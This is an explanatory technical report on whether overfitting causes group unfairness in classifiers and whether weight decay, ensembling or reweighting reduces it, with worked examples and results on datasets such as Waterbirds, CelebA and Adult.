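# Overfitting, regularisation and group fairness in classifiers

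## What do overfitting, regularisation and group unfairness mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. For example, it might label a photograph "blond" or "not blond", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Machine learning builds a classifier by adjusting a model's numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. Overfitting happens when the model learns accidental patterns in those examples that do not recur in new data. Regularisation refers to techniques for reducing overfitting. Weight decay, a very common one, shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Group fairness concerns whether a classifier's errors or decisions differ between groups, such as men and women.

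A simple argument linking overfitting, regularisation and group unfairness is that overfitting makes classifiers unfair, so weight decay should make them fairer. This combines a causal claim, that overfitting produces the difference in errors between groups, with a remedy claim, that weight decay or some other regulariser reduces that difference. Either claim could be true without the other. Overfitting could cause the difference even if weight decay, at the strengths people use, fails to stop the overfitting. Weight decay could also reduce the difference by changing which patterns a network learns, even if overfitting didn't cause it.

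### Training error, test error and memorisation

Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, measured over all examples or separately for each group. Most classifiers are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers) over the training set, with no fairness term.

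*Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates overfitting by fitting a linear model with 200 weights to 300 noisy examples. The true weights would give a loss of 0.5, yet the training loss drops to between 0.2 and 0.3, so the model is fitting noise. Its loss on held-out examples reaches a low of 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the data and then climbs, usually to between 1.1 and 1.9. A model that always gave the same answer would have a loss of 1.5.

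Interpolation means fitting every training example, so that training error is zero. A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to interpolate. A model memorises a training example when it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. A model can interpolate without memorising much, since it may get most examples right from patterns they share with other examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use "memorisation" more loosely, to mean fitting a small group's training examples perfectly through patterns that fail on new members of the group.

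Near a certain model size, interpolation is overfitting taken to its limit. As a model gains parameters, test error typically falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every example. Beyond the threshold, test error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. Linear regression shows how this happens. With as many weights as examples, there is generally one exact fit, and its weights may have to take extreme values to reproduce the noise. With more weights than examples, there are infinitely many exact fits, and choosing the one with the smallest weights can give much steadier predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the variance of the fit, which can explode near the threshold and then shrink. This does not mean that larger models always generalise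 better.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to work three decades before the deep learning literature took it up. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) reports rigorous accounts for linear regression and a few related models, but no complete theory for deep networks. For this report, the useful point is that model size and overfitting are different things. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) replaces the established phrase "benign overfitting" with "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies bad generalisation. These results concern average error, which can be very low even when a model does badly on a group that makes up one per cent of the data.

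### Measures of group unfairness

Write h(X) for the classifier's prediction, Y for the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and A for the group. Four rates, each computed within a group a, supply nearly everything:

- accuracy: P(h(X) = Y | A = a)
- true positive rate: P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)
- false positive rate: P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)
- positive prediction rate: P(h(X) = 1 | A = a)

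A group gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure on test data, so the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Demographic parity requires equal positive prediction rates, whatever the true labels. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, or the minimum over groups g of P(h(X) = Y | G = g), so it is a level rather than a gap.

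Suppose a classifier screens 250 people, 200 from group A and 50 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 6 | |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 | |
| False positives | 10 | 2 | |
| True negatives | 90 | 38 | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Positive prediction rate | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

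This classifier is nearly fair by the accuracy gap but badly unfair by equal opportunity, since a qualified member of group B is four times as likely to be a false negative as a qualified member of group A. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so its gap is also 30 points. For equalised odds, some authors report the larger of the true positive and false positive rate gaps, here 30 points, and others report their mean, 17.5 points.

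Worst-group accuracy depends on how one defines the groups. If the groups are A and B, it is 88%. Many papers instead use a separate group for each combination of attribute and true label, which makes four groups here. Worst-group accuracy is then 60%, the accuracy on the ten members of group B whose true label is positive.

Unlike the other measures, demographic parity would show a gap here even if the classifier made no mistakes. Half of group A is truly positive but only a fifth of group B, so the gap would be 30 percentage points, and less overfitting could not remove it. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) note in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* that a classifier that answers "yes" to everyone satisfies demographic parity but is useless. Any gap can also close through levelling down, in which results get worse for the better-off group and nobody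 gains.

Test error is training error plus the generalisation gap, so a difference in test error between two groups is the difference in their training errors plus the difference in their generalisation gaps. An interpolating network has zero training error on every group, so its whole accuracy gap is a difference in generalisation gaps. This follows from the definitions and does not show that overfitting causes the accuracy gap. A network that stops short of interpolation may have the same test error on the smaller group, but make mistakes just as often on that group's training examples. Its generalisation gap on that group is then zero, even though its test error is no lower. Evidence that overfitting causes the accuracy gap has to show the smaller group's test error falling when overfitting falls.

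### Weight decay and other regularisers

The classical way to restrain a model is to add a penalty on large weights to the training loss L(w):

L_λ(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty, called the L2 penalty. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with two thermometers in one room. A model can add their readings, using weights (1, 1), or it can use weights (501, −499), which give almost the same answer when the readings agree but amplify any small difference between them. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a very small λ strongly favours (1, 1).

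Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step of size η (the learning rate) down the slope of the loss, turns the penalty into this update:

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The method is called "weight decay" because each training step multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one before making the usual update. In linear regression, some weights shrink more than others. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance μ, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the fitted weight by μ/(μ + λ). The weight therefore barely changes when μ is much larger than λ, and shrinks almost to zero when μ is much smaller.

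The penalty and the decay are the same thing only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull as well, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for such optimisers no L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay. Their alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately. In the form that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give, the update is

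θ ← θ − γ m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − γλθ

where θ stands for the weights, γ for the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ for running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε for a small constant. Loshchilov and Hutter's own λ does not carry the factor γ, and common software libraries have long labelled the L2 penalty "weight decay". A reported weight decay of 0.1 therefore means little without the optimiser and the formula behind it.

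Weight decay seems to do more in modern networks than the textbook account suggests. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million pictures. When training passed over the data many times, networks with weight decay still reached zero training error but had lower test error than networks without it. Small weights alone do not explain this, because runs that ended with the same weight norm and training loss differed in test error according to their learning rate. They propose that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss from sinking towards zero. In their account, the randomness in the training steps then persists and steers the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

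Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay also slows the growth of the loss surface's sharpest curvature during training, and that the consequences differ between architectures. In language models of up to 4 billion parameters, Han and colleagues found that stronger decay made the internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier and improved later fine-tuning, sometimes even when it made the original model slightly worse. They also found less overfitting, with the gap between validation and training loss falling steadily as decay rose in one group of models. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) supports something close to the capacity explanation for two-layer networks, where decay gradually lines neurons up in shared directions so that a wide network acts like a narrow one.

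Weight decay has many effects, so it is an imprecise way to test the causal claim. If a group gap shrinks as λ rises, reduced overfitting is only one possible explanation, and if the gap does not change, the network may still be interpolating the training data.

Four other regularisers recur in the fairness literature. Early stopping ends training before the network fully fits the training set. In the 200-weight example above, stopping at the best moment did almost as well as weight decay, but that moment could not be identified from the training loss. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that predictions cannot rely on any single unit. Flooding sets a minimum for the training loss and reverses the direction of the updates whenever the loss falls below it. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped, flipped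 or blended images, which makes it harder for the network to fit the incidental details of any one image.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets appear again and again in this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenery. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is a shortcut feature: it predicts the label for most training examples but fails for some groups. (Papers say "spurious feature".) CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut feature is gender, since very few of the men are blond. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

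| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

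A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right, and one that answered "not blond" for every man in CelebA would be right about 98% of them. Waterbirds on land and blond men are the minority groups here, meaning groups with few training examples. High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a particular group. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and their colleagues used ordinary training to fit ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, almost perfectly to CelebA, it reached 94.8% average test accuracy but only 41.1% on its worst group. On Waterbirds the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%.

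Waterbirds consists of images of birds grouped by background, so it contains no people whom a classifier could treat unfairly. Tan and colleagues include it in their fairness benchmark for continuity with earlier work, but warn that datasets of this kind may be too simple to reflect real fairness problems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels. The corrections can matter because one group has 56 images, few enough for a handful of wrong labels to make a difference.

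CelebA is closer to a fairness problem in the ordinary sense. With "blond" as the positive label, accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, and the difference between it and accuracy on blond women is an equal-opportunity gap. Results on CelebA are comparable only when the task is the same, and Tan and colleagues predict wavy hair rather than blond hair. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a single prediction changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

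## Why would overfitting hurt a small group more than a large one?

The gap in test error between a small group S and a large group L equals their gap in training error plus G(S) − G(L), where G(g) is the generalisation gap on group g. An interpolating classifier has zero training error on both groups, so its gap in test error is G(S) − G(L). This identity does not explain why G should be larger for the small group.

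Sample size is the obvious reason, and statistical learning theory turns it into a separate bound for each group. Suppose a group supplies n training examples, and let H be the set of classifiers that the model can represent. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every classifier in H satisfies

G(g) ≤ R_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_n(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the best classifier in H can match n labels chosen by coin flips. It equals 1 if H can match every possible labelling and approaches 0 if H can barely beat chance. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights can match any labels on 250 typical examples, so for a group of that size the bound rules out no error rate. The same classifier cannot match every labelling of 5,000 examples, so R_n(H) is below 1 for the larger group. The bound's other term is also smaller for the larger group. With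 δ = 0.05, it is 0.077 for 250 examples and 0.017 for 5,000.

One can tighten the small group's bound by using data from both groups to discard classifiers that do badly on the training objective, then measuring the complexity of those that remain. The bounds are still only upper limits on the generalisation gap, so a larger bound for the small group does not show that its gap is larger. They also become uninformative for a network that can fit any labels on both groups.

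A large generalisation gap may also be due mostly to wrong labels rather than to fitting accidental patterns. Suppose a random 20% of labels are wrong in one group and 5% in another, in both the training and test data. Even the best possible classifier would then have test errors of 20% and 5%. An interpolating classifier has zero training error on both groups, so this 15-point difference appears entirely in its generalisation gaps. No regulariser can remove the difference without making one group's predictions worse than they need to be.

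### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these causes. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a classifier on each. At a given input, the main prediction is the majority vote of those classifiers, and the optimal prediction is the label that is more likely to be right. Then:

- noise is the probability that the true label differs from the optimal prediction
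- bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise
- variance is the probability that a single classifier disagrees with the main prediction

Averaged over the members of group a, with some adjustments of sign and weight, these add up to the group's expected error, N_a + B_a + V_a. The expected group gap is therefore

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The result covers the overall error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

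In this decomposition, overfitting appears mainly as variance, because a classifier that has learned the chance patterns in one training set will change when it is trained on another. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), which applies the decomposition to deep image classifiers, describes variance as the additional error from generalising to new data. A small group has fewer examples, so chance patterns are less likely to average out. Chen and colleagues give unequal sample sizes as one possible cause of unequal variance. Another, when the model has high capacity, is a wider spread of features in one group.

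Variance adds to the error on an image when most classifiers get it right, and subtracts from it when most get it wrong. Suppose 70% of the classifiers get an image with no label noise right. Its bias is 0, its variance is 30%, and its average error is 30%. If only 30% get a second such image right, its bias is 1 and its variance is again 30%, but the classifiers that disagree with the majority are correct, so variance is subtracted and the average error is 70%. Removing the variance would cut the error on the first image to zero and raise it to 100% on the second.

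Sample size explains only some of what Chen and colleagues found in three datasets. One of these, Adult, contains census records for 32,561 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an error rate 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, although men make up two thirds of the data. Its false negative rate was higher for women, at 44.8% against 38.8%. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the false negative gap by 40%, as one would expect if variance caused much of it. But the fitted learning curves implied that gaps of about 4 points in the false negative rate and 8 points in the false positive rate would remain even with unlimited data. By one estimate, the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men's incomes seem harder to predict from these features however large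 the sample.

Group size was an even poorer guide to error in MIMIC-III, where the task was to predict deaths in hospital from clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more data would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more features for these patients, such as laboratory results.

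Sample size mattered most for book reviews from the website Goodreads. The mean squared error in predicting ratings was 0.358 for books by women, which were 18% of the data, and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves showed almost no difference in noise between the two groups. Adding reviews of books by both women and men lowered both errors but kept the difference between them. Adding only reviews of books by women brought the error for those books well below the error for books by men.

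They conclude that developers should find out what causes a gap before constraining the model, because extra examples or features can lower error without reducing any group's accuracy. They also warn that regularisation, which adds bias, is "not guaranteed to improve or preserve fairness". They infer this from the decomposition rather than from experiments that vary the strength of a penalty.

### A worked example with ridge regression

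Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, is simple enough to show fully how regularisation trades variance for bias. In this example, each group has its own model with 50 orthogonal features, each scaled to variance 1. In both groups, the true weights have a squared norm of 1 and the outcome noise has variance 1. With n training examples from a group, least squares estimates each weight with variance 1/n, so the squared errors of the 50 weights add up to 50/n on average.

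Ridge divides every estimate by 1 + λ. The weights then fall short of the truth by a fraction λ/(1 + λ), which is the bias, while the variance shrinks by a factor of (1 + λ)². The expected excess error, meaning squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise, is

(λ² + 50/n) / (1 + λ)²

| λ | Large group (n = 5,000) | Small group (n = 250) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
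| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.300 | 0.047 |

The unpenalised models also show why training error can mislead. Their expected training error is 1 − 50/n, or 0.80 for the small group and 0.99 for the large one, so the small group looks better served. On new outcomes, however, its expected error is higher, at 1.20 compared with 1.01. The generalisation gaps are 0.40 and 0.02. In the identity, the difference of 0.19 in error on new outcomes is the sum of the difference in training error (−0.19) and the difference in generalisation gap (0.38).

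Both groups have the same bias, so it cancels when we subtract their errors, leaving a gap of 0.19/(1 + λ)². The gap shrinks as λ increases, but the small group's error falls only until λ = 0.2. Beyond λ = 0.5, both groups have higher error than with no penalty, so the smaller gap is a case of levelling down. At λ = 1, the gap has shrunk by three quarters, but the large group's error is 25 times what it was with no penalty.

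Tuning for average error would not find the best setting for the small group. Average error over all 5,250 people is lowest at a λ of about 0.019, where the small group's error has fallen only from 0.200 to 0.193. The steady shrinkage of the gap also depends on the two groups having equally strong signals. A penalty can widen the gap if it removes more of the small group's signal, as can happen when that group's useful features are rare.

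### Groups that share one model

Most classifiers apply one set of weights to everyone, and this changes the argument about sample size. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse linear regression for two groups whose true weights, β_S and β_L, may differ. The designer puts weight w on the large group's squared error and 1 − w on the small group's. If the features have the same covariances in both groups, the best shared weights are

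β_w = wβ_L + (1 − w)β_S

Ordinary training weights groups by their size, so with 5,000 and 250 examples the large group's weight w is about 0.95. If the features again have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the best shared model has an excess error of 0.907D² on the small group and 0.002D² on the large one, where D² is the squared distance between β_S and β_L. More data in the same proportions would not change this, because the error comes from bias. Shortcut features can make β_S and β_L differ, since the weight that suits the large group is wrong for the small one.

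Finite samples add estimation error on top. Let β̂ be the fitted weights, R_g the expected squared error on group g, and Σ_g the covariance matrix of its features. Then

R_g(β̂) − R_g(β_w) = (β̂ − β_w)ᵀΣ_g(β̂ − β_w) + 2(β̂ − β_w)ᵀΣ_g(β_w − β_g)

The squared term never lowers either group's error. The other term can be positive or negative, and its weighted sum over the two groups is zero, so random variation in sampling can lower one group's error while raising the other's by more. Fallah and colleagues call this a redistribution of risk. Under their conditions, when the samples are large and the features within each group are uncorrelated with equal variances, a given group has lower error than under the ideal shared model in close to half of all draws.

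On average, though, overfitting need not hurt the small group more. If the designer knows the covariances and uses the best estimator, the expected increase in error is the same for both groups whenever their covariances are equal, even if one group supplied far fewer examples. This is because the classifier applies the same weights to both groups, so mistakes in the weights affect both. The result does not hold exactly when the designer must estimate the covariances, but a simulation with 15 features and groups of 50 and 30 still gave roughly equal increases. When each group had 30 examples but one had more widely spread features, the error rose more for the group with the wider spread.

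The ridge example gave the opposite result, with 20 times as much estimation error for the small group, because each group had its own model. Whether overfitting hurts the small group more therefore depends on how far the model can fit that group separately. A large neural network shares its weights across groups, but it may be flexible enough to fit a few unusual examples with little effect on its other predictions, which would make it more like separate models. The analysis by Fallah and colleagues cannot show whether this happens, because it requires at least as many examples from each group as there are features. They extend it to logistic regression, a linear classifier, but only as an approximation.

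They also derive rules for collecting data. If the covariances are known, the designer should sample more from the group with noisier outcomes, more widely spread features or more weight in the objective. If the covariances are unknown and the groups' true weights differ greatly, the best samples are closer to equal in size.

Some gaps between groups remain even with unlimited data and when the same true weights apply to everyone. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) add the same amount of random measurement noise to every person's features. In one example, the outcome equals a hidden quantity that averages 1 in the majority and 4 in a minority half its size. The noise reduces the fitted line's slope from 1 to 8/11 and pulls predictions towards the overall mean, so the line underestimates the average minority member's outcome by 0.55 and overestimates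 the average majority member's by 0.27. A ridge penalty on the slope flattens it in the same way, so shrinkage can create a gap even without overfitting.

### Bagging and ensembling as variance reduction

Ensembling is a more direct test of the variance explanation than weight decay, because it averages out disagreement between models without penalising their weights. Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. Deep ensembles usually train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their predicted probabilities.

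In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) combined 20 networks with identical architectures and training settings. On the CelebA blond-hair task, average accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%, while accuracy on blond men rose from 9.4% to 21.8%. Random differences between training runs therefore explain some of the errors on this group. The ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five blond men. All 20 networks learned from the same images, so averaging them could not remove errors caused by chance features of that training set.

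Ko and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes of equal size. With ResNet50, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 58.3% on the ten worst classes and from 92.4% to 93.5% on the ten best. Pairs of smaller ResNet18 networks disagreed on 39.9% of test images from the worst classes but only 7.8% from the best. Variance can therefore differ sharply between groups of the same size, presumably because some classes are harder to tell apart. Part of the gain on the worst classes may be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked those classes by a single model's accuracy. The CelebA result does not have this problem, because the group of blond men was defined in advance.

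The evidence from tabular data is more mixed. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained models on many resamples of each dataset and measured how often they agreed about the same person. If B models cast B₀ votes for one label and B₁ for the other, the chance that two of them agree is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7 with random forests. Nearly a quarter scored around 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which model made them.

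Their bagging method abstains when the score is below 0.75, which means that it answers only if about 86% of the models agree. A "super" version bags the models once before applying the same rule, and so abstains less often. They compared both with the average single random forest on Adult and on 2017 mortgage applications from New York:

| False negatives | Single model | Bagging with abstention | "Super" version |
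|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Adult, men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Adult, gap | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Mortgages, Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Mortgages, other applicants | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Mortgages, gap | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

Cooper and colleagues report that the groups' error rates came close to equal in this way on almost all of their benchmarks, without any fairness method, and that Adult was one of two exceptions. On the mortgage data, both groups had fewer false negatives, but the gap grew because the drop was larger for the better-off group.

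These results are weaker evidence that variance causes group gaps because they cover only the people for whom the ensemble gave an answer. On Adult, the error was close to 40% among the cases it left out and 8% among those it answered, so much of the improvement comes from leaving out hard cases. The "super" version, which leaves out fewer cases, narrowed the Adult gap by only half a point.

The measure also seems to differ from the usual false negative rate. Chen and colleagues found a higher rate among women on Adult, whereas this table has more false negatives among men. About 30% of the men in Adult earn over $50,000, and 38.8% of that 30% is 11.6% of all men, which matches the table. The same calculation for women gives 4.5%, near the table's 5.3%. The percentages therefore look like shares of the whole group rather than of its truly positive members. If so, the differences are not equal-opportunity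 gaps.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembling widened the gap between groups on several tasks. They trained ResNet50 networks on FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, to predict whether a person was at least 40 years old. An ensemble of ten was 2.2 points more accurate than the average single network, but the demographic-parity gap between men and women also grew by 2.2 points. The equal-opportunity gap grew by 1.7 points because the true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. When the networks predicted gender instead, the equal-opportunity gap between age groups narrowed by 0.7 points. On chest X-rays, all the changes were below one point.

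Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to how much the networks' predictions vary within each group. They tested this with an artificial task built from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input for the first group contained the same picture twice. Each input for the second contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment, and networks could rely on either one. Their predictions therefore varied more for the second group, and only that group gained from ensembling.

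This fits the decomposition of error into bias, variance and noise, and helps reconcile the results. The group whose errors come more from disagreement between models tends to gain more from averaging. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, that was the group with lower accuracy, so the gap narrowed. On the FairFace age task, men already had the higher true positive rate and gained more, which widened the gap. Before averaging, variance had made the gap smaller than the difference due to bias and noise. Schweighofer and colleagues returned the gap to the single-network level by using a separate decision threshold for each group, while keeping the ensemble's accuracy.

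## Do models large enough to fit every example treat groups less equally?

A model with enough parameters to fit every training example can rely on a shortcut for most of the data and memorise the exceptions, which a small model cannot do. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that this can make large models much worse for minority groups, although the result depended heavily on how they trained the models. They measured worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group the model classifies least accurately. Each group combines a label with a shortcut attribute, as in "blond men".

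### Model size with reweighted training

In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues mostly used reweighting, which divides the loss ℓ on each example by its group's share p of the training set:

L_rw(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) / p(gᵢ)

Every group then contributes equally to the total. For CelebA, they trained ResNet10, a small image network, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained ResNet18, converted its output to 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted logistic regression to those features. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) used almost the same Waterbirds set-up with ordinary training and reached zero training error at about 400 features (*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*).

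| Dataset | Training | Worst-group error, small models | Worst-group error, overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Reweighted | 25.6% at best | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 26.6% at best | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | Ordinary | over 50% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | about 44% | about 44% |

The best reweighted models, a CelebA network of width 1 and a Waterbirds model with 90 features, misclassified 12.4% and 17.7% of the training examples in their worst group, while the large models misclassified none. Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest model.

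With ordinary training, model size made little difference to performance on the worst-performing group, because even small models did badly on it. Reweighting helped small models, but stopped helping once a model could fit every example. This finding is narrower than the claim that large models are less fair.

### Counting the exceptions

Suppose a training set of bird images has 1,000 majority examples, where the background matches the label, and 50 minority examples, where it does not. A core feature, the bird's shape, points to the wrong label in 10% of each group. A rule based on the background gets all 50 minority examples wrong, while a rule based on shape gets 105 wrong, 100 in the majority and 5 in the minority. To fit every training example, a model must memorise the ones its rule gets wrong, so it has fewer than half as many to memorise if it relies on the background.

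The number of exceptions matters because of how training selects among exact fits. When an exact fit exists, gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the smallest-norm separator. With labels y coded as 1 and −1, this separator is the weight vector w with the smallest ‖w‖² for which y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

Now give each example, besides its two features, a long vector of random noise with squared length s. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. A linear model can memorise example i by adding α times that example's noise vector to its weights. This shifts the score of example i by αs, leaves the other scores almost unchanged, and adds α²s to the squared norm. A shift of size c therefore costs c²/s. If the chosen feature takes the values 1 and −1 and has weight 1, an exception starts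 with y(w·x) = −1 and needs a shift of 2. With k exceptions, the squared norm is

‖w‖² = 1 + 4k/s

For s = 1, this gives 201 for the shortcut and 421 for the core feature, so the smallest-norm fit uses the shortcut. If we keep only 50 of the majority examples, the shortcut still leaves 50 exceptions, but the core feature leaves only 10. The squared norms are then 201 and 41, so the smallest-norm fit uses the core feature instead.

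A fit can also use both features, but this does not help the minority. When s is small compared with the number of examples, the smallest-norm fit to all 1,050 puts a weight of 0.30 on the core feature and 0.68 on the shortcut. The memorised noise does not help with new examples, so the classifier follows the shortcut wherever the two features disagree. It gets every new minority example wrong and every new majority example right. On the balanced set of 100, the weights are 0.80 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, and the error is 10% in both groups.

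The argument assumes that each memorised example adds the same amount to the norm of the model's weights. In the proof by Sagawa and colleagues, this follows because the noise vectors have nearly equal lengths and lie at nearly right angles to one another. This may not hold for real photographs. If the waterbirds on land resemble one another, a single pattern may fit many of them, and counting them as 50 separate examples overstates how much they add to the norm. The argument also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model could instead favour the shortcut because the core feature is accurate but complicated, a case their analysis does not cover.

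### Why reweighting stops working

The same example accounts for the differences between training methods. A model too small to memorise the exceptions to its rule misclassifies them during training. Reweighting makes each of the 50 minority examples count 20 times as much as a majority example, so the shortcut's errors now have a total weight of 1,000, compared with 200 for the core feature's errors.

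| Training method | Exceptions with the shortcut | Exceptions with the core feature | A small model uses | An interpolating model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 105 | the shortcut | the shortcut |
| Reweighted | 1,000 (weighted) | 200 (weighted) | the core feature | the shortcut |
| Balanced subset | 50 | 10 | the core feature | the core feature |

Reweighting does not change the final interpolating model because the loss can approach zero on every example at once. Multiplying some of those losses by 20 affects how quickly the model's weights converge, but not their final direction. For logistic regression on data that allow an exact fit, reweighted and ordinary training converge to the same classifier.

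This mechanism differs from the extra variance that comes with a small sample. Another training set with the same mix of groups would again favour the shortcut, so models trained on different samples would make the same errors. The decomposition by Chen and colleagues counts such errors as bias. That may be one reason most of the errors on blond men remained in the ensemble by Ko and colleagues.

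### The simulation and the theorem

Sagawa and colleagues tested the two factors, a large majority and a clean shortcut, on artificial data. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 core inputs centred on the label and 100 shortcut inputs centred on the shortcut attribute, which matched the label for 90% of examples. The core inputs had a variance of 100 and the shortcut inputs a variance of 1. With reweighting, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%.

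The number of exceptions each set of inputs leaves fits this result. The average of the 100 core inputs has a variance of 1, so its sign is wrong about 16% of the time, which leaves roughly 476 exceptions. The average of the shortcut inputs almost always matches the attribute, so relying on the shortcut leaves only the 300 minority examples as exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, the shortcut would have left 1,500 exceptions, and the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut inputs with noise centred on zero.

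They then varied how noisy the shortcut was. Small models beat large ones only when the shortcut inputs were at least as clean as the core inputs. Simple counting would put the turning point at a shortcut about twice as clean as the core inputs, so the count is only a rough guide when a model can combine two noisy features.

Their theorem proves the effect under extreme conditions for a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut feature and N noise features. The data must include at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 times as many majority examples. The core feature must be wrong at least 16% of the time, the shortcut must have almost no noise, and the noise vectors must not be too long. Once N is large enough, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds with high probability, whether or not training reweights the groups. If the imbalance and core noise are the mildest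 permitted and the shortcut is noiseless, a reweighted model with no noise features and unlimited data has an error below a quarter.

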